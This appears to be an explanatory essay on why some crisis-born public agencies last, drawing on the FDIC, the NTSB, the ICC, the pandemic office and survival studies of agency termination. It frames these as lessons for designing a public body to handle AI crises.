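# Why some post-crisis institutions last: federal deposit insurance, the NTSB and the design of an AI crisis body

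## What counts as a crisis-born institution and what counts as lasting

Governments often respond to a disaster by creating a new organisation or rebuilding an old one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, and in the same act abolished the Immigration and Naturalization Service and divided its work among the new department's units. Miriam Vincent, an attorney at the Office of the Federal Register, told Government Executive for its article *Flattening Government* that agency closures and reorganisations cluster around such events.

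A crisis-born body is a public organisation that a government founds mainly in response to a disaster, a panic or a scandal. Many such bodies disappear within a few years, but a few become permanent parts of the state, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and, more loosely, the National Transportation Safety Board. Knowing why some survive could help anyone designing a public body for crises caused by artificial intelligence, since they will want it to still exist when a second crisis comes.

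The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees bank deposits. If an insured bank fails, a depositor gets back up to $250,000 per bank and per category of account. According to the FDIC's *What We Do*, the agency insures more than 4,000 institutions and directly examines more than 2,700 banks. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually sells its deposits and loans to another. Congress appropriates no money for the agency, which is funded by assessments, the premiums banks owe for their insurance. The FDIC was created in response to a banking panic. By its count, about 9,100 American banks suspended operations between 1930 and 1933, 4,000 of them in 1933. By March 4, 1933, the day of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration, every state had declared a bank holiday, an official closing of the banks. On June 16, Roosevelt signed the Banking Act, which created the corporation over stiff opposition.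 The FDIC traces state experiments with deposit insurance back to 1829, but the panic gave the idea a majority in Congress.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the air, on roads and railways, at sea and in pipelines. It has about 400 employees and five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. For each accident it issues a finding of probable cause, which explains why the accident happened and assigns no legal liability, and it recommends changes to prevent the next one. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* gives a total of more than 153,000 aviation accidents investigated since 1967. The term "crisis-born" fits the NTSB only loosely. Congress gave the job of investigating aircraft accidents to the Department of Commerce in 1926. The job passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and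 to the NTSB in 1967, when Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation. Decades of air crashes contributed to these changes, but the 1967 decision was an administrative reorganisation. Congress reasoned that one organisation with a clear mission would do more for safety than separate agencies for each mode of transport. The NTSB is therefore better evidence on how a body keeps going when disasters are its daily work than on what happens to bodies founded in a panic.

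### Three senses of lasting

An organisation can last in law, meaning that no act or order has ended it. Its function can last even if another body carries it out under a different name. Or the organisation can last in working order, with the people and money to do its job well.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator of railroad and later trucking rates, shows how far these can differ. Congress founded it in 1887, after nearly two decades of bills on railroad regulation and a Supreme Court ruling that barred the states from regulating interstate traffic themselves, so it was not crisis-born. Its end, though, is unusually well documented. *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024), a study for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the commission's staff fell from 2,168 in 1978 to 647 in 1993, while Congress deregulated much of the railroad and trucking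 business. President Clinton signed the *ICC Termination Act of 1995* on December 29 of that year. Title I abolished the commission, and Title II created a successor, the Surface Transportation Board.

The ICC therefore ceased to exist in law after 108 years, but some of its functions continued. The new Surface Transportation Board took over the remaining railroad work and some other cases, while the Department of Transportation took over trucking matters, including the movement of household goods, according to the board's *ICC Information*. The commission's orders on the surviving functions stayed in force until changed, and its sitting members moved to the board to finish their terms. But the board had a budget for only 135 posts in fiscal year 1998, and much of the old regulation had ended.

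Whether the commission still functioned well before it closed is a separate question. In its last year, its workforce fell from 600 to 302 and two-thirds of its office space stood empty, according to Government Executive. Much of the earlier shrinkage had followed the repeal of its duties, so the smaller staff had less work to do. But in the last two budgets, Congress cut the commission's money before settling which duties would remain, and the regulated industries objected that Congress was defunding the commission without repealing the statutes it enforced.

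That is the beginning of hollowing out, the loss of staff, money or leadership while an organisation still exists in law. A fuller case is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which is clearly crisis-born. Congress established it in 2022 in response to mistakes in the handling of Covid-19, as CNN's Goodman reported in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. The Biden administration opened it in July 2023 to take over the duties of the White House teams for Covid-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). Goodman put its staff at about 20, while NOTUS, in *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, reported a peak of 15 in 2024. By the end of June 2025 all of them had left, although the administration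 was legally obliged to maintain the office, as Think Global Health pointed out. The office had no staff for about a year, until the administration appointed Sara Brenner in July 2026. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as director, and The New Republic reported in *Trump's Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* that she was the only member of staff.

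The OPPR always existed in law, but it did no work for a year. People disagree about what happened to its function. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* defends the change in part, arguing that the administration had moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, where other biodefence work already sat, and that a reorganisation should not by itself count as a decline. That is a fair point about the organisation chart, but a weaker one about the work. The Atlantic Council concedes that staff cuts left the White House with fewer officials to deal with biological threats, and Think Global Health reported that the small team at the National Security Council gradually left too, until its head resigned in July 2025.

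An institution can be hollowed out while it keeps its funding. The Associated Press article *CDC Has Zombie Programs. Congress Funds Them, But Few People Are Left* (2026) describes programmes on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Congress still funds but that lack the staff to function. Congress can also defund an institution without abolishing it, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Fifteen years later, Government Executive still called the office "defunded (not technically abolished)". A researcher who relied only on statutes would have had to count it as a surviving institution.

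Working order is the hardest of the three to measure, even when an institution's record looks good. By the FDIC's figures, nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, and another 52 uninsured banks closed. More than 9,000 banks had failed in the preceding four years. Yet in its annual report for 1934, the FDIC attributed the drop largely to government loans to banks, the earlier collapse of the weakest ones, and a recovering economy. It is more practical to count legal endings and note hollowing out separately. Long survival does not prove merit either, since the ICC lasted fifteen years after Congress deregulated trucking and much of the railroad business.

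### Why researchers speak of transitions

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of central government organisations and found that they disagreed on what counts as an organisation's death. Researchers who study political control treat almost any structural change as an ending, because each change is an act of power over the organisation. On this view, one form ended and another began when the Dutch government renamed its Air Traffic Security agency Air Traffic Control Netherlands in 1998. Researchers who study how institutions adapt over time count an institution as dead only when it ceases to exist in any form.

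Some researchers use a broad definition that counts a change of parent organisation as a termination. By that definition, the original NTSB ended after seven years, when Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, and a new agency with the same name began. The ICC would have ended in 1889, after two years, when Congress moved it out of the Department of the Interior. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen used a stricter definition in their 2010 study of New Deal organisations. They counted a body as terminated only if its structure and leadership had changed as well as its name and function. By that test, even the closure of the ICC is not quite clear-cut, because the same people stayed on to run its successor.

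In the reviewed studies, the share of organisations that end each year ranges from 0.4 percent under the strictest definition to 3.1 percent under the loosest. Definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because the studies also cover different countries and decades, and the rate is 2.3 percent in one study with a fairly strict definition.

Kuipers and colleagues propose recording "transitions" instead, and define their terms in an encyclopedia entry, *Organizational Demography* (2017). Termination covers full abolition, merger with another organisation, and a split into new autonomous ones. Transition includes termination, but also absorption by another organisation and succession by one with a new name, level of operation or other new structural features. The ICC's closure was both a termination and a succession. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, is a clearer example of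 absorption, because Congress abolished it in 2010 and moved its functions to three existing agencies, including the FDIC.

Logging every transition with its type and date is mainly useful because it lets other researchers choose which ones to count. Someone who wants a strict count can leave out renamings and changes of parent organization, while someone studying political control can keep them. Researchers can also record a small change without deciding what it meant. A new name may be the adaptation that saves an agency or the first stage of its dismantling, and often only later events show which.

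The simplest rule for comparing the causes of survival is to count an organisation as terminated when it legally ends, whether its functions stop or pass to another body. By that rule, the ICC was terminated in 1995 and the OPPR still exists, though much diminished. The NTSB's 1974 move counts as a transition because the board kept its name and job, though this is arguable, since Congress formally re-established it.

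### Bodies built to end

Some organisations close early because their founders meant them to. In 1933, with railroad business down by half since 1929, Congress created a Federal Coordinator of Transportation to help the railroads cut waste and duplication. Over the next two years the coordinator sent Congress four reports. Congress acted on one of the main recommendations, federal regulation of trucking, in 1935, and let the office's authorisation expire in 1936, as Hogue recounts. The office had delivered its advice and Congress had used some of it, so its closure after three years was not an early death, though it would look like one in a table of agency lifetimes. An early death is a closure that leaves the job undone, like that of the National Credit Corporation, which bankers organised in October 1931 to lend to weakened banks. It failed within weeks, before the worst of the panic, though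 as a private venture it falls outside the definition of a crisis-born body.

The usual sign of a temporary design is a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Kuipers and colleagues found that organisations with such a clause are less likely to survive. But an end date in the founding law is weak evidence on its own that a body was meant to be temporary. The Banking Act of 1933 set an end date for the FDIC's first insurance fund only to make way for a permanent plan. Congress extended the fund twice and then, in 1935, replaced the original permanent plan with a different one, and the corporation kept operating throughout.

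### Five candidate causes

The FDIC has a plausible claim to every feature that people credit with keeping such bodies alive, so its survival cannot show by itself which of them mattered. That takes bodies that had the feature and died, or lacked it and lived. The candidates are these:

- Founding by statute: an act of the legislature is harder to undo than an executive or departmental order.
- Routine work: tasks that recur every week give a body something to do, and to point to, in the years without a crisis.
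- A clear and limited mandate: the law or order fixes what the body must do and what it leaves to others.
- A constituency with money: organised groups would lose something if the body closed, and can act on it.
- Independence: fixed terms, party balance on a board and similar rules limit a president's or minister's control.

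## How long crisis-born agencies live

The closest thing to a census of crisis-born bodies covers the New Deal, the federal programmes Franklin Roosevelt's government created in response to the Great Depression. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) searched the government's official directory and found 63 federal organisations that dated from Roosevelt's first term. More than half closed within twelve years, and 16, including the FDIC, were still open in 2007.

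It is hard to judge that death rate without knowing the rate for ordinary agencies, or to explain why 16 bodies survived without comparing them with the 47 that closed. Political scientists make both comparisons with survival analysis, a family of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

### Hazard rates and hazard ratios

A hazard rate is the chance that an organisation still open will close in the next short period, usually a year. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies, and each year 4 percent of those still open close. Four close in the first year and about three in the tenth, because fewer are left, but the hazard rate is 4 percent throughout. The government has 66 agencies left after ten years and 29 after thirty.

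A hazard ratio is the number by which some feature multiplies an agency's yearly risk of ending. A ratio below 1 means the feature lowers the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it raises it. If founding by statute has a hazard ratio of 0.5, agencies founded by statute face a risk of 2 percent a year where others face 4 percent. Of 100 agencies founded by statute, 82 would remain after ten years and 55 after thirty, compared with 66 and 29 of the others. Halving the risk therefore makes a modest difference in the first decade and a large one over thirty years.

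Most of the estimates below come from the Cox model. Each time an agency closes, the model compares its features with those of the agencies that reached the same age and stayed open. The model's coefficients are logarithms of hazard ratios, so a coefficient of 0 means no effect, and a coefficient of −0.73 means a hazard ratio of e^−0.73, or about 0.48. An agency still open when the study ends counts as having lasted at least until then. The FDIC, for example, is recorded in the New Deal data as lasting at least 74 years. Leaving such agencies out would understate how long agencies last.

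### The agencies missing from the early count

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and, as Boin and colleagues report, found that 15 percent of the earlier group had gone. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, describes the same work as finding 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or only 6 percent. The two percentages cannot both describe the agencies of 1923. Since 27 is 15 percent of about 180, the 421 probably includes agencies founded after 1923 and still open in 1973, which by definition had not closed. If so, 15 percent is the better measure of how many of the 1923 agencies closed.

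Even 15 percent is a poor guide to a new agency's prospects, because Kaufman looked at only two dates, fifty years apart, and missed every agency that opened after the first and closed before the second. By the dates in Boin and colleagues' appendix, 43 of the 63 New Deal bodies had closed before 1973, so a comparison of 1923 with 1973 would have missed them all. Kaufman's sample also favored durable agencies, since he covered only the executive departments, and many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state.

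Lewis closed the gap by following each agency from its creation. He listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the official directory, the *United States Government Manual*, which has an appendix of terminated bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's own text gives 62. His data contain one observation for each year of each agency's life, 6,550 in all, so an agency's chance of ending in a given year averaged about 3.8 percent.

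This is somewhat above the range of 0.4 to 3.1 percent that Kuipers and colleagues found in their review, perhaps because researchers calculate the yearly rate differently. Lewis also defines an ending fairly loosely. He counts the National Archives as a new agency from 1949, when it moved into the General Services Administration with a new name and added duties. Boin and colleagues count it as a survivor from 1934 because it kept its director, staff and building.

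Lewis estimates that the hazard of closure was about half as high for agencies founded by statute as for those founded by executive action. Lewis also estimates that the hazard was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, since closing an agency usually takes agreement. It was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. The increase was largest when full control passed from one party to the other, but Lewis puts it at 236 percent in one passage and over 260 percent in another, so only its direction is safe to use.

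These figures also suggest that public agencies are more fragile than their reputation implies. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reviewed 33 studies of organisational mortality and found the highest average rates in the American federal government, above those of private firms. That comparison is weak because she had excluded the two groups of firms with the highest death rates, and much of what remained was newspapers, large corporations and telephone companies. She also published the review in a journal that she edits.

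### Risk by age

An average hazard of 3.8 percent does not show at what age an agency is most likely to die. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, because it has had time to gather clients who will defend it. Theories of agency design suggest instead that an agency well protected by its founding coalition should be safest at birth and become more likely to die as that coalition breaks up.

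Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. Politicians who create an agency do not know whether it will be competent or do as they intended. They learn mainly from failures and scandals, which are rare. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they have reason to wait for more evidence, and in the first year there is almost none. After several years the worst agencies have failed often enough to be worth closing, and an agency that gets past that point has probably shown that it seldom fails. Some agencies never fail often enough to be closed.

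To test this, Carpenter and Lewis took 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out those designed to be temporary. By the end of 1997, 227 of them had ended. The median age was 12 years, counting surviving agencies at the age they had reached by then. The raw hazard rate peaked at about five years, with a second bump at 28 that probably reflects how few agencies were left to observe. In the fitted models, the peak fell between year 5 and year 12. The paper's abstract gives five years and its conclusion gives twelve, so the exact year is uncertain.

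The data count against a steady fall in the risk of closure from birth, but not conclusively. In the most flexible model, the odds of closure in year 5 are about twice those in year 1, but the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. A more restrictive model decisively rejects a steady fall, though it allows only two shapes, a fall or a hump. The most cautious reading is that the first year is fairly safe and the risk is greatest sometime in the following decade. For a body founded in a crisis, memory of the crisis fades over the same period.

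Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. This contradicts the usual claim that tight budgets lead to closures, but it fits their argument about the costs of closing an agency. The government has to pay for severance and relocation and make concessions to the agency's defenders before it saves anything, and another agency often inherits the programmes. This finding is less secure than the one about age. The effect shrank when they allowed for the number of new agencies founded each year, and in one of three models it was no longer statistically significant.

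The study had no data on failures, so it could not test the central step in its reasoning, that closures follow soon after visible failures. A rival explanation is that the founding coalition takes a few years to lose power. The hump in closures remained when the study controlled for changes of party, which is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out.

### The New Deal bodies

Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis recorded whether an agency was founded in response to a crisis, so the New Deal study by Boin and colleagues matters more here than its size would suggest. All 63 bodies in it began under the same president, with Democrats in control of Congress, in the same economic emergency. This let the researchers compare designs without also comparing eras.

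The agencies Boin and colleagues studied were created during a crisis, but not necessarily because of it. They include the National Archives and a commission on the boundary between Virginia and the District of Columbia. With that caveat, crisis-born agencies do not seem much more likely than others to close early. By Boin and colleagues' count, 54 percent closed within twelve years, against 49 percent of Lewis's post-war agencies. The true gap may be wider, because Boin and colleagues were less ready than Lewis to count a reorganisation as a closure.

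Most of the New Deal bodies either closed early or lasted a very long time. Nineteen lasted five years or less, and twenty lasted at least fifty. After 1965, none closed until 1989, when Congress abolished the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, the FDIC's counterpart for savings and loan associations.

Of the bodies that ended, 83 percent ended under a Democratic president and Congress, compared with 45 percent in Lewis's data. This is partly because Democrats held both branches until 1947, and most of the closures came before then. The founders or their own party decided that these bodies were no longer worth keeping, so hostile successors cannot explain the early closures. Hostility may have mattered later. In the fullest model, a Republican House multiplied the hazard of closure by about nine, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to nearly 80.

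The eight relief organisations, which dealt with poverty and unemployment, are the clearest example of why founders close agencies they created. They lasted 8.1 years on average, against 31.3 for the rest. Their risk of being closed was low at first but rose above that of other bodies at about five years. Boin and colleagues think this happened because poverty and unemployment eased, and that formal end dates had little to do with it.

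#### Boards that endanger and then protect

Lewis's later work had led Boin and colleagues to expect that a board or commission at the head of a body would protect it, because a president can less easily take over a board than replace a single administrator. They found that the effect depended on age. In their fullest model, the hazard ratio for a body with a board, compared with a body without one, is

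exp(3.447 − 1.851 × ln t),

where t is the body's age in years and ln is the natural logarithm. In year 2, ln t is 0.693, the bracket comes to 2.164, and the ratio is about 8.7. In year 20, ln t is 2.996, the bracket comes to −2.098, and the ratio is about 0.12. The ratio equals 1 where the two terms cancel, near 6.5 years. The same calculation for independence, meaning that a body sits outside any existing agency's chain of command, uses 1.987 and 1.171 and crosses 1 at about 5.5 years.

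| Age in years | Hazard ratio, board or commission | Hazard ratio, independent body |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These numbers are far from exact. If they were exact, anyone founding a crisis body would face a trade-off, since the design that protects it in its second decade would make it much less likely to survive that long. The standard errors are 1.607 on the 3.447 and 0.874 on the 1.851, so both estimates only narrowly pass the usual test of significance. At age 1, where the logarithm is zero, the formula gives a hazard ratio of 31, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to more than 700. The information about closing comes from 47 closures, to which the model fits 20 coefficients, although Boin and colleagues argue that 1,854 yearly observations make the conclusions robust.

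The pattern is still visible without a model. Seventeen of the 63 bodies have "board" or "commission" in their names. Ten of these closed, eight within six years and the last in 1947. The other seven, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, were still open in 2007. Names are a rough guide, because Boin and colleagues counted 30 bodies with a board or commission structure, including the FDIC, whose name doesn't mention one. Even so, the list makes it hard to conclude that a board protects a body from the start.

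Boards may appear to protect older agencies only because the board-led agencies with short-lived jobs have already closed. Three of the early closures were labour relations boards for single industries (coal, steel and textiles), and they may have closed because their jobs were so narrow. The board-led agencies that remain have lasting work, so their hazard would be low even if having a board did nothing to protect them. The model cannot separate this sorting from a real change in the effect of having a board.

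The evidence on distance from the president is even less reliable, because the result reverses depending on how distance is coded. On a five-point scale, more distant bodies were at greater risk for about the first four years and safer afterwards. When Boin and colleagues recoded the same information into simpler categories, insulated bodies were safer for about fourteen years and at greater risk afterwards. This makes the finding a poor basis for designing an agency.

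### Founding by law and end dates

Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of founding by law on survival, although bodies created by law lasted 36.9 years on average and the others 22.8. In a model that controls for the bodies' other features and for political conditions, the coefficient is 0.358 with a standard error of 0.540. This corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 4.1.

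Lewis's estimate, a ratio of 0.48 with an interval from about 0.37 to 0.63, lies at the edge of that range, so the New Deal result is too imprecise to overturn his. The comparison groups also differ. Lewis compared statutory agencies with all those created by executive action, while Boin and colleagues compared them with a middle group whose origin was neither clearly a law nor clearly an order. The eight bodies that did originate in an executive or departmental order lasted only 8.5 years on average. Carpenter and Lewis compared statutory agencies with those created by executive order and estimated a ratio of about 0.35. On balance, the statistics favour some protective effect of a statute, mainly because of the post-war data.

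The evidence on sunset clauses is similarly mixed. Boin and colleagues counted a fixed budget or an official cutoff date as a sunset clause, and eleven of the New Deal bodies had one. These bodies lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 for the others. The estimated hazard ratio is about 1.7, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 4.0, so the data are consistent with anything from a somewhat lower risk of closure to a fourfold one. Lewis found a much clearer effect for agencies designed to be temporary, whose hazard was about 3.7 times that of other agencies. These were bodies with a discrete, time-bound job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings and loan associations. Such a body closes when its work is done, whereas an end date on a continuing job can be extended, as happened in the FDIC's early years.

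An end date may even help a body survive. Boin and colleagues suggest that critics may leave a body alone if they expect it to expire anyway, and that its staff have a strong reason to prove their worth before the date arrives. They offer these as guesses about why some bodies outlived their sunset clauses, and nobody has tested them on this population. A sunset clause did not reliably end a New Deal body, and eleven cases are too few to show how much it raised the risk of termination.

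### Does adapting help?

No design feature protected the New Deal bodies throughout their lives, so Boin and colleagues concluded that founders should give a body enough flexibility to change its structure and mission as conditions change. This advice has a long history in the study of organisations. Kaufman had also suspected that adaptability kept agencies alive.

Later research on 142 independent federal agencies did not support the idea that flexibility helps an agency survive. Agencies that adapted proactively had a higher hazard of termination, though staying the same did not significantly improve an agency's chances either. One reason may be that agencies already in trouble are more likely to seek a new mission, in which case the change is a symptom of danger and not its cause. Another may be that a new mission can antagonise people who tolerated the old one. When Republicans closed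 the Office of Technology Assessment, many of them resented its expansion into areas such as health care, according to Carpenter and Lewis. Either way, flexibility cannot simply replace the five candidate causes as the explanation for survival.

### Why the FDIC and the NTSB are not enough

Anyone who studied only the FDIC and the NTSB would risk survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from survivors without examining the failures. Both agencies have a board, are based on an act of Congress, and are now outside the cabinet departments, so it would be natural to credit these features with their survival.

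The New Deal figures show the problem with studying only survivors, which leaves out bodies that had the same features but closed. Of the 63 bodies, 30 had a board or commission, 27 were independent and 25 were created by law. Only 16 of the 63 survived to 2007. So even if every survivor had all three features, at least 14 bodies with a board or commission, 11 independent bodies and 9 created by law had closed by then.

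Some agencies also survive by luck. The 47 closures over 1,854 yearly observations give an average risk of closure of about 2.5 percent a year. If all 63 bodies had faced that same risk every year, about ten would still have been open in 2007. The actual number was 16, and the clustering of closures in the early years shows that the bodies did differ in risk. But some of the features that seem to distinguish old agencies may have had nothing to do with their survival.

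Including the agencies that failed removes survivorship bias, but it does not show that design made the others last. Founders choose a design for reasons that may also affect how long an agency survives. Congress is more likely to legislate for a body that already has wide support, and a president may use an order for a job he expects to be short. The halved hazard that Lewis found could therefore partly reflect the support that produced the statute. He controls for the economy, war and party, but not for how much backing each agency had when it began. The New Deal study helps by holding the era constant, but founders still chose each body's design with its job in mind.

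The data are also old and record only formal endings. Lewis's data stop in 1997 and those of Boin and colleagues in 2007. Carpenter and Lewis did not count an agency as ended if budget cuts had left it ineffectual but it still existed in law, partly because they considered such cases rare in the second half of the twentieth century. The White House pandemic office had no staff for about a year, but all of these studies would have counted it as surviving because it still existed in statute.

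None of these studies measured whether a body had routine work, how clearly the law set out its mandate, or who stood to lose if it closed. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to include the strength of each agency's interest-group support, but thought that measuring it for each of the more than 6,500 agency-years in their data would be highly taxing. Evidence on these possible causes has to come from the histories of particular agencies.

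## Founding by statute or by order

Founding by statute has the best statistical support of the candidate causes, mainly from Lewis's post-war data. The statistics do not show how a statute would protect a body, but particular cases can help with that.

The first argument for a statute is that it makes a body harder to abolish. A president or a cabinet secretary can each revoke their own orders with a signature, without anyone else's agreement. Abolishing a body that Congress founded normally takes a new statute, which needs a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A few determined defenders can stall such a bill in committee.

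A body founded by statute also tends to start with allies in Congress. House and Senate committees usually consider its powers before it is founded, and some of their members sponsor the bill. The same committees then oversee the body, so a few legislators know its work and have a reason to defend it. A body founded by order may also have supporters in Congress, but it can be created without them.

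Ending an agency founded by statute has not always required a vote in Congress. For much of the twentieth century, a president could move or merge agencies through a reorganization plan, which took effect unless Congress blocked it. Franklin Roosevelt used one in 1940 to end the Air Safety Board, which Congress had founded by statute two years earlier. The weakest point in the argument for founding by statute is its assumption that opponents must legally abolish a body to stop its work.

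### How Congress founded the FDIC

The 4,000 American banks that suspended operations in 1933 cost their depositors about $540 million. By the FDIC's figures, that was 2.15 percent of all deposits in the country's commercial banks. Between 1921 and 1929, annual losses had never exceeded 0.23 percent. An average of more than 600 banks a year failed in the 1920s, but this caused little alarm because most were small, rural and reputedly badly managed.

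States had tried insuring bank creditors long before the federal government did, mostly without success. An essay from the Cato Institute recounts that New York set up a fund to protect bank creditors in 1829, and by the early 1840s it was broke. Michigan's fund collapsed after five years without paying the creditors it covered anything. Vermont let banks leave its scheme whenever they liked, and by 1859 none were left. Schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa did much better. Their member banks had unlimited liability for one another's debts, which gave them good reason to watch one another, but a federal tax on state banknotes ended all three schemes. Eight more states, most of them dependent on one or two commodities, tried again in the early twentieth century. All eight schemes had failed by the spring of 1930, mainly because of the farming slump of the 1920s. These schemes were backed by state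 law, but that did not help them once they ran out of money.

The failures of the state schemes gave opponents of federal deposit insurance a strong case. Roosevelt wrote to a supporter in October 1932 that insurance would make bankers and depositors careless and drain the Treasury. At his first press conference as president, he said off the record that there would be no government guarantee. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, the elder statesman of banking in Congress, pointed to the state schemes and preferred to let banks spread their risks over a wider area by opening more branches. The president of the American Bankers Association called insurance "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". According to Flood's *The Great Deposit Insurance Debate*, large banks expected to end up paying for the failures of small ones, and federal deposit insurance had already failed in Congress more than 150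 times in fifty years.

Henry Steagall of Alabama, who chaired the House Committee on Banking and Currency, championed deposit insurance because it would let thousands of small independent banks survive without branches. The House had passed an insurance bill in 1932, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it. After the panic of early 1933, the public supported Steagall. Business Week reported that April that neither Congress nor the voters would accept a banking bill without insurance. Glass gave way and put a version of it into his own bill.

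Both men's bills included a one-year delay, which the Roosevelt administration had demanded. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan objected that "the need is greater in the next year than for the next hundred years". He proposed a temporary fund that would insure each depositor up to $2,500 from January 1, 1934, until a permanent plan began on July 1, with the Treasury covering any shortfall. Vice President John Nance Garner, who had pushed the 1932 bill through the House, was presiding over a judge's impeachment trial in the Senate. He suspended the trial, called the Senate into regular session and had Vandenberg offer his amendment, which passed by a wide margin.

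Deposit insurance nearly failed because of the amendment. The House negotiators objected to the temporary fund and gave in on June 12 only after the senators threatened to strip insurance out of the bill. Roosevelt had threatened a veto if insurance stayed in. Congress still passed the bill with insurance on June 13, and six House members voted against it. The bankers' association urged its members by wire to telegraph Roosevelt asking for a veto, but he signed the bill on June 16.

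The FDIC was founded against the president's wishes, so no executive order would have created it in 1933. The ability to create a body the president opposes is a real advantage of statutes, and survival statistics cannot capture it because they include only bodies that were founded. The FDIC's founding is weaker evidence that the statute kept it alive afterwards, since a measure popular enough to overcome the president, Glass and the bankers' lobby might have lasted on any legal footing.

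### A trial before the permanent vote

The Banking Act of 1935 brought a permanent deposit insurance plan into effect in August 1935, days before the temporary fund was due to expire. Congress had already extended that fund twice. In June 1934 it added a year, to July 1, 1935, and raised the limit to $5,000 for most depositors. In June 1935 it extended the fund to August 31 because it was still debating the bill that became the 1935 act. Some historians, including Maues in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, mistakenly write that the fund became permanent in July 1934.

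FDIC officials had asked for the first postponement because they wanted more experience of running an insurance scheme, some states still had to pass laws so that their banks could take full part, and many banks were still rebuilding their capital. The delay also gave Congress time to replace a demanding plan. The original permanent plan would have charged banks whatever assessments the losses required and made every insured bank join the Federal Reserve System within two years. It would have covered the first $10,000 of a depositor's money in full, three-quarters of the next $40,000 and half of anything above that. It never took effect, and the plan Congress adopted in 1935 kept the $5,000 limit and closely resembled the temporary scheme, as Flood notes.

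By then the FDIC had been insuring deposits for about twenty months. It had started with only three months to examine almost 8,000 state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. By the end of 1933 it had approved 83 percent of those that applied and rejected 12 percent. On its first day, the fund covered 13,201 banks, including 90 percent of all commercial banks. When the law let insured banks outside the Federal Reserve leave in mid-1934, only 21 commercial banks did. So did 169 mutual savings banks, many of them because they thought themselves safer than commercial banks and did not want to pay the same rate.

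The bankers' association also changed its mind. In April 1934, ten months after the association campaigned for a veto, its executive council publicly endorsed the temporary plan. Few insured banks failed that year, so the insurance had not yet been put to a hard test. But opponents had predicted in 1933 that it would never work, and by 1935 Congress could judge it by its own record as well as that of the state schemes.

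The 1933 act made this a fairly safe trial. If Congress had agreed on nothing in 1934, deposit insurance would have continued, because the original permanent plan was due to start on July 1 unless the FDIC's critics won a vote to stop it. The FDIC's supporters needed a vote only to improve the terms.

The FDIC's counterpart for savings and loan associations was also founded by statute, but it did not last. Congress provided for the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation in June 1934 and abolished it in 1989. By then it was overextended by about $200 billion, according to Flood. A statutory basis cannot explain why the FDIC outlived this insurer, but it did mean that Congress had to pass a law to close it.

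### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board never had a statute of its own. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2021). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered the board that September under a general power to set up advisory committees (*Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board*, Federal Register, 2022). The first members, a mix of federal officials and outside experts, took their seats in February 2022. Their job was to study major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The founders modeled the board loosely on the NTSB but gave it no power to compel evidence.

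Under the order, the board also had to be renewed every two years. The secretary of homeland security was to extend it as he or she thought appropriate, unless the president directed otherwise. The board would therefore lapse if the secretary did nothing, unlike the FDIC's insurance, which would have continued without further action by Congress.

The board completed three reviews in its first three years, which *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes in detail. The first dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the second with Lapsus$, a group of hackers who broke into large organisations by simple methods. The third, published in 2024, concerned a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which the hackers stole tens of thousands of messages from senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable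 and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then instructed all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene, who led the team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board, is not a neutral judge of it, but Nadella's directive is good evidence that the board's reports could matter.

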